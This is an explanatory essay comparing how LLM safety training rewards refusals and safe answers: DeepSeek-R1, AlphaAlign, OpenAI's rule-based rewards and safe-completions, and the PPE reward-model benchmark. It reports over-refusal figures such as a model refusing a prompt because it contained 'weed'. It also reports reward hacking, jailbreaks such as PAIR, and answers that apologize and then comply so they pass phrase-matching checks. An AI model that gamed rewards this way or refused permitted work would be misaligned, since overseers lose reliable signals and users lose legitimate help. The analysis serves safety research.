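A developer who cannot keep hazardous questions out of a training set can still score them differently from other prompts. The simplest way is to sort the prompts in advance, so that a verifier checks the answer to an algebra problem and a request for bomb-making instructions is scored in a way that favours refusal. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its reasoning model R1. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further in *AlphaAlign* and used a program to check whether the model refused.

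### The rewards for R1

*DeepSeek-R1* first appeared in January 2025 and later in *Nature*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team responded to peer reviewers by adding details about the training data and the model's safety.

In the second of R1's two stages of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added general prompts to the reasoning problems and used this reward:

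Reward = Reward_reasoning + Reward_general + Reward_language

The first term, for reasoning prompts, adds an accuracy score and a format score with equal weight. The second, for general prompts, adds a reward model's score and a format score. The third is the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the intended language, included because R1 tended to mix English and Chinese. Each answer should get only one of the first two terms, although the formula appears to add all three, because DeepSeek describes using rule-based rewards for reasoning prompts and reward models for general ones.

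DeepSeek also divided the general prompts into a helpfulness set and a safety set, each with its own reward model:

| Prompts | Number | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | The answer matches the reference |
| Programming | 17,000 | The program passes the tests |
| Science | 22,000 | The chosen option matches the key |
| Logic | 15,000 | The answer matches the key |
| General, helpfulness | 66,000 | The helpfulness reward model's score |
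| General, safety | 12,000 | The safety reward model's score |

To train the safety reward model, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses and labelled each response safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The labels therefore apply to responses, and the prompt determines only which reward is used. The safety reward model evaluates R1's reasoning as well as its final answer, while the helpfulness model evaluates only the final answer.

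DeepSeek used the general prompts and their reward models only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training against a reward model led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. The limit protected R1's abilities, but it also restricted the safety reward to those 400 steps.

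### A hazardous question among the science problems

Chemistry makes up 46.5 percent of the science questions and biology 30.7 percent, for a total of about 17,000 questions. Each question has four to eight options, and the model earns the accuracy point by picking the right one. DeepSeek describes the set's subjects, format and reward but does not mention screening for hazardous questions. Any account of what would happen to a hazardous question in the set is therefore an inference from the reward.

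Suppose that a question asks for a step in making a banned toxic agent. If accuracy and format are worth one point each and every response has the right format, the rewards would probably look like this:

| Response | In the science set | In the safety set |
|---|---|---|
| Right option, with a dangerous explanation | 2 | Low |
| Wrong option, with a harmless explanation | 1 | High |
| Refusal | 1 | High |

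Moving the question from one set to the other reverses the ranking of the same responses. In the science set, the reward doesn't account for harm, just as ether0's doesn't.

Between the two stages, DeepSeek also had the model answer many reasoning questions, kept only the correct answers and used about 600,000 of them for supervised training. This filtering would have removed refusals of science questions too.

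The effect on R1 was probably small. Picking an option is very different from writing a protocol, and DeepSeek took science questions for the supervised stage from published textbooks and online repositories, which probably contain few dangerous ones. The 12,000 safety prompts may also have taught the model to refuse hazardous science questions that were not among them. The gap would matter more if a developer used the same design with open-ended chemistry or virology problems.

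### R1's safety results

DeepSeek wrote 1,120 risky test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model from the same base, is the most useful one here:

| Result | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, all questions | 17.6% | 25.2% |
| Unsafe answers, illegal activity | 17.3% | 28.9% |
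| Flat refusals, all questions | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| Unsafe answers with an outside filter | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| Flat refusals with an outside filter | 25.4% | 27.3% |

R1 gave more unsafe answers and refused less often, as one would expect if correctness training had made it less cautious. But the two models also differ in much of their later training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effects of those other differences.

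The filter works outside the model. It flags conversations that contain certain keywords. DeepSeek-V3 then checks each flagged conversation against 11 safety standards and can have it withdrawn. On six public safety tests, R1 averages 95.0 percent with the filter and 85.9 percent without it. Anyone who downloads R1 gets it without the filter, and DeepSeek recommends adding a similar one.

R1's lowest score without the filter was 35.0 percent, on the HarmBench test, against 67.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek attributes this weakness to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics, so the gap is weak evidence of how R1 handles questions about weapons. When the judge saw only the final answers, R1's score rose to 58.0 percent. Its reasoning evidently contained much material that its answers left out, even though the safety reward model had scored both.

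DeepSeek rates R1's safety as moderate, roughly level with GPT-4o. It also warns that a jailbroken R1, one that a user has tricked out of refusing, could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. In that case, the correctness training would have made R1 better at producing the plans even if it had not weakened its refusals.

### A program that checks for refusal

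AlphaAlign needs no labelled responses. Each training prompt carries a label, harmful or benign, and a program checks whether the response is a refusal. The model first has to write some reasoning about whether the request is safe and then its answer, each between its own markers. A format check, V_f, is 1 if the markers are in place. A refusal check, V_r, is 1 if the answer contains any of 20 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The reward is:

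Harmful prompt: R = r_f · V_f + r_a · V_r

Benign prompt: R = r_f · V_f − r_a · V_r + H

Here r_f is the weight for format and r_a is the weight for refusal. A refusal earns r_a on a harmful prompt and loses r_a on a benign one.

H rewards helpfulness only on benign prompts. A reward model scores every answer in a group, and AlphaAlign compares the scores with GRPO's advantage formula. It then replaces negative results with zero, so that a mediocre answer isn't penalized, and also gives refusals zero. Zhang and colleagues take only this formula from GRPO and train the model with PPO.

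Suppose that both weights are 1 and the model gives four properly formatted answers to a harmless question:

| Answer | Reward model's score | H | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4 | 1.63 | 2.63 |
| Adequate | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the prompt is labeled harmful instead, a refusal earns 2 and any other response earns 1. An accurate recipe for a poison therefore scores below a refusal, whereas a correctness reward would rank it above one. The accurate recipe also scores the same as an incorrect recipe or a harmless remark about chemistry, because the refusal check is the only part of the reward that depends on the answer's content.

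### AlphaAlign's results

The training set was small: about 3,000 harmful prompts, 3,000 ordinary instructions, and XSTest, a published set that includes safe questions with dangerous-sounding words. Fewer than 200 training steps were enough for large gains. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on plain harmful requests and on several kinds of jailbreak. One of these, PAIR, has another language model keep rewording a request until the target complies. The table also gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking questions that each model answered, and the change in its scores on school mathematics and general knowledge:

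| Model | PAIR attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions answered | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.7% → 4.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% | +4.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 10.8% → 0.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% | −8.3 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.4% → 0.2% | 96.3% → 93.1% | +2.9 | −1.6 |

The models resist jailbreaks impressively well for so little training. On 520 plain harmful requests, the requests' success rate fell to zero for all three models, though it had started below 2 percent.

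Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they claim to have broken the trade-off between safety and usefulness. The largest model's refusals of harmless questions nearly doubled, from 3.7 to 6.9 percent, and the Llama model lost 8.3 points in mathematics. A rival method, which interrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful, left the largest model answering 98.9 percent of the harmless questions. That method also stopped nearly all the PAIR attacks, but it did worse than AlphaAlign on plain harmful requests. AlphaAlign did improve all three models at following general instructions, and general ability suffered when the team removed the helpfulness reward.

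The team scored the attacks by applying the refusal check first and then Llama Guard, a safety classifier. If a stock phrase was enough to count an attack as failed, a model that apologized and then complied would have looked safe in both training and testing. The published examples are plain refusals and show no sign of this, but the success rates alone don't rule it out.

### OpenAI's earlier rules

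A year before AlphaAlign, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, described a more detailed way of scoring refusals. The OpenAI team began with a written policy that assigns each kind of request one of three responses. The model should comply, refuse briefly, or refuse with more care, as when someone who mentions self-harm asks for methods. A language model then grades each answer on simple yes-or-no statements, such as whether it apologizes, judges the user or provides any part of what they asked for. The total reward is:

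R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ

R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φᵢ is mostly the grader's estimated probability that one statement is true, and wᵢ is its weight. The team fitted the weights to artificial examples that they had ranked according to the policy.

This approach catches answers that a phrase list misses, such as one that apologizes and then supplies part of the forbidden material. When the policy calls for a refusal, such an answer falls into the lowest class. The approach depends heavily on the grader, though. On examples the team had labelled by hand, the smallest grader got 43.8 percent of the statements right and the largest got 93.6 percent.

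Mu and colleagues report a combined score for safety and usefulness of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety judgments and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone. Training on human judgments had made the model overcautious, so the main gain was in answering safe requests. The policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, so it is unclear how well the rules would handle a technical question in virology.

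### One question, two defensible labels

Even OpenAI's rules use the category of the request to determine which response is ideal. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), refusal training of this kind treats a prompt's safety as a binary decision. A binary decision works for a request to poison a neighbour, but not for many of the questions that virologists ask.

A vaccine researcher or someone with worse intentions could ask why a virus grows poorly in the laboratory. A careful answer would explain the general causes without giving a full protocol, but AlphaAlign probably wouldn't give that answer the highest reward under either of its labels. If the prompt is labelled harmful and both weights are 1, the careful answer and the full protocol each earn 1, while a refusal earns 2. If the prompt is labelled benign, a refusal earns 0 and the full protocol probably earns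 the most, because a helpfulness model tends to favour completeness.

DeepSeek's sorting has a milder version of the problem. If the virology question is in the helpfulness set, the reward doesn't measure danger. In the safety set, a refusal should score well even if the person had a good reason to ask, because the reward doesn't measure usefulness. R1's 5.6 percent rate of flat refusals suggests it was not especially cautious, so the risk of rewarding needless refusals may have been small in practice.

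Phrase matching introduces further errors. A response that says "I'm sorry to hear that your reaction failed" and then gives a working procedure would earn the refusal points because it contains a stock phrase. The GPT-5.5 responses that declined a protein-design task and then named the right tools for it would earn them too. On a benign prompt, a helpful response that says "I cannot recommend this recipe highly enough" would be penalized for over-refusal.

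A prompt may also have a harmful purpose that no single part of it states. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested this by splitting up a harmful goal and scattering the pieces through a long text. Two versions of a small R1 model with extra safety training always refused when the text stated the goal outright, but refused less reliably when they had to piece it together. The extra training also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.6 percent to 41.2 percent in one version and to 36.4 percent in the other, which was trained with a method called STAR-1. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another model trained with STAR-1 that refused a harmless instruction because it contained the word "weed". Both results show how a model can learn to react to a prompt's wording rather than its purpose, although neither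 method is AlphaAlign.

### What a simple label has going for it

The case for prompt labels is mainly practical. Zhang and colleagues needed a little over 6,000 labelled prompts and four graphics processors, while DeepSeek labelled 106,000 responses for its safety reward model alone. A sceptic could also read all of AlphaAlign's labels and its 20 phrases in a few days and point out the wrong ones, whereas nobody can inspect a reward model that way.

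Because the label is fixed, a model in training also cannot argue that a request for a nerve agent was benign and have it scored that way, though it can learn to get around the phrase list. A language model that judges answers may accept a clever justification, and DeepSeek did not use reward models on its reasoning problems because they are prone to reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge one danger of the label's simplicity, which is that someone could deliberately swap the labels and use the same method to train a model to comply with harmful requests.

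In some scientific tasks, the prompt is the best place to check for danger. ether0's retrosynthesis problems, for example, name the target molecule, so a program could compare each target with the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention before training and label the matching prompts as harmful. AlphaAlign's reward would then score a refusal higher than a workable route to any listed compound.

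### Methods from 2026

Several newer methods keep the prompt label but check more of the response. In *Self-ReSET* (2026), the verifier checks separately whether the final answer is safe and whether it is a refusal. The model is rewarded only if the answer meets both the safety and the helpfulness requirements for that prompt. An apology followed by a dangerous recipe would fail the safety check, but AlphaAlign's phrase list cannot detect this failure.

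*SAVeR²* (2026) also rewards the reasoning. A verifier model checks whether the written reasoning reaches the right judgment about the request and whether the final answer agrees with it. For benign prompts, the model is likewise rewarded for concluding that the request is harmless and then answering it. This is directly relevant to the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach found, where models justified answering requests that they could recognize as unsafe. AlphaAlign also asks for safety reasoning, but its reward does not depend on what the reasoning contains.

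Better training prompts can help without any change to the reward. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts about the same event or institution, where one asks for a factual explanation, which the model should give, and the other asks it to advocate or persuade, which it should refuse. The model therefore can't tell from the topic alone whether to answer. Adding these pairs sharply reduced wrongful refusals of borderline prompts, while refusals of the harmful prompts stayed high.

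A score can also have more than two values. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a judge model rates the degree of refusal in responses to benign prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper uses this scale for evaluation, but a reward with a similar scale could distinguish a partly helpful answer from a flat refusal.

Prompts with no single right label are still the hardest. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests whether models adjust the amount and kind of help they give across sets of three prompts, which keep the task roughly the same while the apparent intent is benign, ambiguous or malicious. A reward for the ambiguous version would have to depend on how much of the answer is safe to give, which means scoring the output instead of the prompt.

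## Safe-completions, which multiply helpfulness by safety

In August 2025, OpenAI described a reward that scores the answer itself. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI used this reward to train both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5 to help as much as they can without breaking a written safety policy. The models can then give part of an answer when a question has both innocent and dangerous uses.

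OpenAI illustrates the problem with two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance, one worded like an engineering exercise and the other more bluntly. OpenAI's o3, which was trained either to comply or to refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second, although the details would have been equally dangerous. GPT-5 did not give the details even for the first request. It instead referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

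### Three kinds of response

In the first stage of training, the OpenAI team gave a reasoning model each safety-related prompt along with the written policy for its category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour. They told the model to consult the policy and recorded its reasoning and answer as an example. A judge model, also given the policy, removed the unsafe examples. The model in training then learned to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone, so that it could apply the policy without being shown it.

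OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 in much the same way, but their examples taught a choice between complying and refusing. The new examples teach three responses:

| Response | When the model should give it |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | The request is harmless |
| Safe-completion | The policy restricts the content but does not rule it out, so the model gives general guidance without working details |
| Refusal with redirection | Even a partial answer would be unsafe, so the model briefly explains why and suggests alternatives |

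The policy determines how much detail is too much. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour, the model had to refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The new threshold is "meaningful facilitation", which means the response would make a harmful act materially easier. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for how to commit the act can all cross this threshold. A broad overview of well-known car theft methods does not.

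Whether an answer violates the policy still depends partly on what the user says. If someone announces that they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise permit.

### The two scores

Reinforcement learning follows the examples. For each answer to a safety-related prompt, one reward model gives a safety score s and another gives a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

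r = h × s

The safety score is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy, 0 if it contains a severe or definite violation, and in between if the violation is minor or borderline.

An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked (direct helpfulness) or by serving the user's wider goals and well-being (indirect helpfulness), for example by offering a safe alternative or clearly explaining why the model can't help. A refusal that suggests a safer way forward can therefore earn much more than a bare apology. AlphaAlign's refusal check gives both the same score.

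Both reward models see only the prompt and the final answer, whereas DeepSeek's safety reward model also scored R1's reasoning. Under OpenAI's reward, a model could work out the dangerous details in its reasoning without lowering its reward, as long as it left them out of the answer. This is less of a problem if users never see the reasoning, but it would matter for a model like R1, which anyone can download and run.

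### Product, sum or limit

Suppose that a model writes four answers to a dual-use question in virology. The scores below are invented. The last two columns compare OpenAI's product with a weighted sum, another common way to combine two scores:

| Answer | h | s | h × s | h + 0.5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
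| Safe overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Borderline answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.15 |

Multiplying helpfulness by safety ranks the safe overview first and the dangerous answer last. If the two scores are added instead, the borderline answer comes first and the dangerous answer ranks above the refusal, because a high enough helpfulness score can make up for a safety score of zero.

A larger weight on safety would fix this example. The overview overtakes the borderline answer once the weight exceeds 0.6, and the refusal overtakes the dangerous answer at 0.8. With a weight of 1, the sum ranks all four answers in the same order as the product. But somebody has to find the right weight. Mu and colleagues, whose rule-based reward is a sum, fitted its weights to examples they had already ranked. The product needs no such weight to rule out the worst answers, because a safety score of zero makes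 the whole reward zero.

Because the reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, a flat refusal would score the same as the dangerous answer if the helpfulness model gave it 0 instead of 0.2. This could easily happen, since the scale OpenAI used to evaluate its models puts hard refusals in the lowest grade, which is for answers of no value. Credit for indirect helpfulness lets the model refuse and still score above zero.

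A borderline answer can also benefit from training under the product. OpenAI does not name its reinforcement-learning algorithm, but GRPO would turn the scores in the table into these advantages:

| Answer | Advantage with the product | Advantage with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | −1.36 | +0.07 |
| Flat refusal | −0.49 | −1.65 |
| Safe overview | +1.25 | +0.64 |
| Borderline answer | +0.60 | +0.93 |

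The product pushes the model away from the dangerous answer, while the sum pushes it hardest away from the refusal. Even with the product, the borderline answer has a positive advantage, because its reward of 0.45 is above the group's mean of 0.31. Training would discourage it only as safe overviews became more common. In a group of three overviews and one borderline answer, the mean is 0.56, so the borderline answer's advantage is negative.

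A third option is to set a limit on harm and make the model as helpful as possible within it. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, does this with a Lagrangian constraint, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* notes. Such methods raise the weight on harm while the model exceeds the limit and lower it while the model is within the limit, so the developer doesn't have to choose the weight.

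How well a safety limit works depends on whether it applies to each answer or to the average. If every answer must have a safety score of 1, only the refusal and the overview are allowed, and the overview is more helpful. If the average score only has to be 0.9, the model does best by giving the borderline answer one time in five and the overview the rest of the time, which raises its average helpfulness from 0.60 to 0.66. When the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, the model has no reason to mix in borderline answers, since each one earns less than an overview.

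### The controlled comparison

OpenAI tested its method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with identifying information removed. Two-thirds concerned illicit behaviour, and the rest covered hate, erotic content and sensitive information. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious, judged whether each answer was safe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

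The team compared two pairs of models. The models in the first pair resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe-completions. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in their architecture, data and general ability. The changes from the refusal-trained model to the safe-completion model were as follows:

| Prompts | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, o3 to GPT-5 |
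|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

GPT-5 was also more helpful than o3 on all three kinds of prompt. The controlled pair is better evidence about the method. There, safety improved on dual-use prompts, where a choice between complying and refusing works worst, but fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* suggests that the extra failures on those malicious prompts were probably less severe.

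The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI's scale gives a flat refusal 1, safety advice 2, and a suitable alternative 3. A model could therefore gain a full point by adding safety advice to each refusal, which may be worthwhile but doesn't help with the request.

Averaging helpfulness over only the safe answers also makes the comparison between the two models less exact. If one model answers a difficult question unsafely, that answer drops out of its average, so the two averages cover partly different questions.

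### How bad the failures were

A separate grader, which did not see OpenAI's policy, rated the unsafe answers on four levels by how severe and how likely the harm was. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's failures were more often in the lower two levels. This is plausible, because a partial answer that goes slightly too far should reveal less than a full answer from a model that has mistaken a dangerous request for a harmless one.

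OpenAI also had people compare the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which. They did not see the policy either, and rated safety by their own standards:

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
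| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Safe-completion training reduced the share of clearly unsafe answers by a third in the controlled pair, and GPT-5's share was half of o3's. When reviewers weighed safety and helpfulness together, they usually preferred the safe-completion model.

These ratings are the strongest check on OpenAI's automated graders, but they are weaker on technical subjects. OpenAI chose reviewers with a good record on knowledge-work tasks. These reviewers can probably tell whether an answer would help a shoplifter, but they may not notice the one detail that makes a virology answer dangerous.

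### Results on 620 biology prompts

The team tested biology separately, using 620 prompts related to biological risk, because many legitimate questions in the field could have dangerous answers. Fully detailed answers to many of the prompts could help someone cause harm. Other prompts only looked dangerous and tested for over-refusal.

The two models in the controlled pair were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful on the four-point scale. GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3. The grader rated 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5's (11.0 percent moderate and 3.7 percent high).

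The best-supported conclusion is that the method made biology answers more useful without making them less safe. GPT-5's extra safety may come partly from the method, since OpenAI thinks stronger models learn it better, but it could also come from other differences between GPT-5 and o3. The severity figures are shares of the unsafe answers only, so they don't measure how often either model gave a dangerous answer about biology.

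### Independent tests

Other researchers have found much more room for improvement. *OpenSafeIntent* gave 20 models 115 sets of prompts and scored each answer much as OpenAI's reward does, multiplying its helpfulness by 1 if it was safe and by 0 if not. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, came first with an average of 0.56, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 0.50. The average over all models was 0.42.

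A model can't score a perfect 1 because a third of the score comes from malicious prompts, where it can offer little safe help. GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 on the dual-use prompts alone. GPT-5.4 also generated the test prompts, so its lead warrants some caution.

The most troubling result for OpenAI's method concerns general answers. *OpenSafeIntent* sorted the responses to dual-use prompts by type and counted how many were unsafe:

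| Response to a dual-use prompt | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| General answer on the topic requested | 58.1% |
| Direct answer to the request | 52.1% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 18.7% |

OpenAI's examples teach safe-completion as giving general guidance without working details, but here such answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones. An answer without instructions can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are.

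The figures do not prove that general answers are more dangerous, because models may have given them mostly to the riskiest prompts and the averages cover many models that OpenAI did not train. But the low rate for safer versions of the task suggests that redirecting the user, which OpenAI rewards as indirect helpfulness, may be the more dependable part of its method.

Small changes in wording also affected whether a model answered safely. The researchers gave the models five versions of each dual-use prompt, all with the same meaning. On average, a model answered all five safely in 53 percent of cases and all five unsafely in 21 percent. In the remaining 25 percent, its safety depended on the wording, as o3's did with the fireworks.

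When models were shown the dual-use prompts they had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be suitable, GPT-5.4 was among those that more often chose a restricted answer or a refusal. This suggests that many of its failures came from not following the policy rather than from failing to recognize the risk.

A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also did the grading, and it was least reliable on dual-use answers. On a scale from 0 to 3, its harm ratings for those answers differed from people's by 0.78 points on average, while the human raters differed from one another by 0.56.

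*DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text. The GPT-5 family had the highest average rate of safe completion, at only 7.9 percent. The small GPT-5-Nano reached 12.9 percent but was the least stable when the researchers altered the inputs slightly. The larger models were steadier but still mostly either refused or complied. These rates measure something much narrower than OpenAI's safety scores, so the two are not directly comparable.

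### Safe-completions in OpenAI's 2026 models

In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a "safe completion rate" as its main measure on difficult prompts from real users. The measure checks whether the model's response and actions break the safety policy, but not whether they help, so a flat refusal would pass. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 called a very similar measure "not_unsafe", a more accurate name.

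OpenAI tests separately for needless refusals. Its biology results cover both sides, with the safeguards outside the model switched off:

| Model | Severe-risk prompts handled safely | Dual-use prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts not over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8% | 98.0% | 96.4% |

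From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the share of dual-use prompts handled unsafely fell from 8.9 to 3.0 percent, while refusals of harmless prompts doubled from 1.1 to 2.2 percent. OpenAI says Astra improved on both counts overall, but in biology it gave up a little usefulness for a larger gain in safety. That trade is probably worthwhile. The table doesn't measure whether Astra's safe answers to dual-use questions helped the people asking, though such help was the method's main promise.

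Astra's safety score on cybersecurity prompts from ordinary chats was 97.0 percent, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 98.3 percent. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the product reward, because the models differ in many other ways.

OpenAI still uses parts of the 2025 approach. When it tests Astra against jailbreaks that span several messages, it grades the responses on whether they could meaningfully facilitate harm. It now judges a model's actions as well as its writing, for example when the model can act through services connected to ChatGPT.

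However, who is asking has become more important again. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from people it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This is sensible if the flags are accurate, but it means a safety judge can no longer score every such answer from its text alone.

### Questions scored against a key

OpenAI multiplies helpfulness by safety on safety-related prompts, but much of a model's training may involve other tasks. In the controlled experiment, OpenAI changed the safety training and kept the rest of the post-training data the same. If that other data includes chemistry problems with an answer key, a correct but dangerous answer could earn full marks without receiving a safety score. DeepSeek's science questions have the same gap.

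Multiplying the verifier's score by s would not be enough to close it. As with the scope check for captured flags, a refusal would still score zero, the same as a dangerous correct answer. If one correct answer were borderline, with an s of 0.5, it would be the only response to earn any reward and would get an advantage of +1.73.

OpenAI's reward, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, can favour a refusal because the helpfulness score, h, gives it some credit, which an answer key cannot do. A developer could add that credit to a verifier's score, but this could reward the model for declining harmless questions that it finds hard. If a good refusal earned 0.2 and a correct answer earned 1, a model that could solve a hard algebra problem only one time in ten would score higher on average by declining it.

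Using h instead of a verifier also removes the check on accuracy. A model assigns the helpfulness score, and it may rate a detailed but wrong answer as very helpful. OpenAI's evaluation gives the top grade to clear, detailed guidance that fully addresses the request, and doesn't separately test whether the guidance is correct.

The safety score also comes from a model, and OpenAI wrote the policy behind it and did most of the grading. If the judges used in training and evaluation miss the same kind of unsafe answer, a model can learn to give such answers and still score well. These might look like the GPT-5.5 responses that opened with a refusal and then named the right protein-design tools. A safety judge that gave too much weight to the refusal could score such an answer as safe, and the helpfulness model could then reward naming the tools as a constructive alternative.

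## Preference Proxy Evaluations, a reward-model test labelled by correctness

OpenAI's safe-completion training relies on two reward models, and a flaw in either can carry over to the model they train. Developers therefore want to test a reward model before they use it. The most direct test is to train a language model with each candidate and compare the results, but this is slow and expensive. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a cheaper substitute called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the older method of training on a reward model's scores.

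PPE has two parts. The first is 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. The second is a benchmark labelled by correctness, where the better answer is defined as the one that passes a verifier. A reward model does well on this second part by scoring correct answers higher than incorrect ones.

### Five sources and 81,760 answers

Frick and colleagues built the correctness half from five published tests that a program can grade:

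| Source | Subject | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | The chosen option matches the key |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | The chosen option matches the key |
| MATH | Mathematics | A symbolic solver finds the answer equal to the key |
| MBPP-Plus | Programming | The program passes the tests |
| IFEval | Following instructions | The answer meets the stated constraints |

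Preference Proxy Evaluations uses up to 500 questions from each source. Four language models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, answered each question 32 times, and each source's own verifier labelled the answers.

The team dropped any question that a model always got right or always got wrong, because a reward model would have no mix of correct and incorrect answers to choose between. With some exceptions, they also dropped questions where fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of a model's answers were correct. The lower limit removes questions where a model's few correct answers were mostly luck, with the model picking the correct option after nonsensical reasoning. This left 2,555 prompts with 81,760 answers.

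All 32 answers to a prompt come from the same model, so a reward model can't succeed by recognizing a stronger model's style. The answers also contain mistakes that language models make on their own, which are closer to what a reward model would encounter in training than mistakes planted by a researcher.

PPE has no separate label for a refusal. The multiple-choice prompts include instructions to reason step by step and finish with "the answer is (X)". A refusal doesn't end that way, so the verifier would label it incorrect. Frick and colleagues do not report how many answers, if any, were refusals.

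### Accuracy, best of K and area under the curve

PPE's simplest metric is accuracy. For each prompt, the team drew five pairs of answers, with one correct and one incorrect answer in each pair. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the correct answer, so guessing would score 50 percent.

The second metric imitates a common use of reward models, which is to pick the best of several answers. The reward model R scores K answers to the same prompt, and the metric is the probability that its favourite is correct:

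E[ g(s*) ], where s* is the answer with the highest R(s)

Here g is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Suppose eight of the 32 answers to a prompt are correct. If K is 4, about 30 percent of the four-answer samples contain no correct answer, so a perfect reward model would pick a correct answer about 70 percent of the time. A random choice would be correct 25 percent of the time.

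Frick and colleagues plot this probability for every K from 1 to 32. A larger sample is more likely to include a correct answer, but also more likely to include an incorrect one that the reward model scores too highly, so the curve can turn downward. They report the curve's highest point, its value at 32, and the average squared gap between the reward model's choices and the best available ones.

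The third metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The team calculated it after rescaling the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1.

The best reward model in the original results, Athene-RM-70B, had an average accuracy of 69 percent. A baseline that favours longer answers got 46 percent, although it matched 59.8 percent of the human votes in the other half of PPE. Correctness labels are useful because a reward model can evidently match many people's choices without identifying the correct answer.

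### Nine reward models on Chatbot Arena

To test whether the metrics predict anything useful, Frick and colleagues trained nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. The Llama model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the team paired the answer it scored highest with another of the 16, which served as the rejected answer. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

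Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the models over six days in September 2024, casting 12,190 votes. The nine trained models had ratings between 1172 and 1216, and the original Llama model had 1178. Four of the nine rated slightly below the model they started from, though the differences were within the margin of error.

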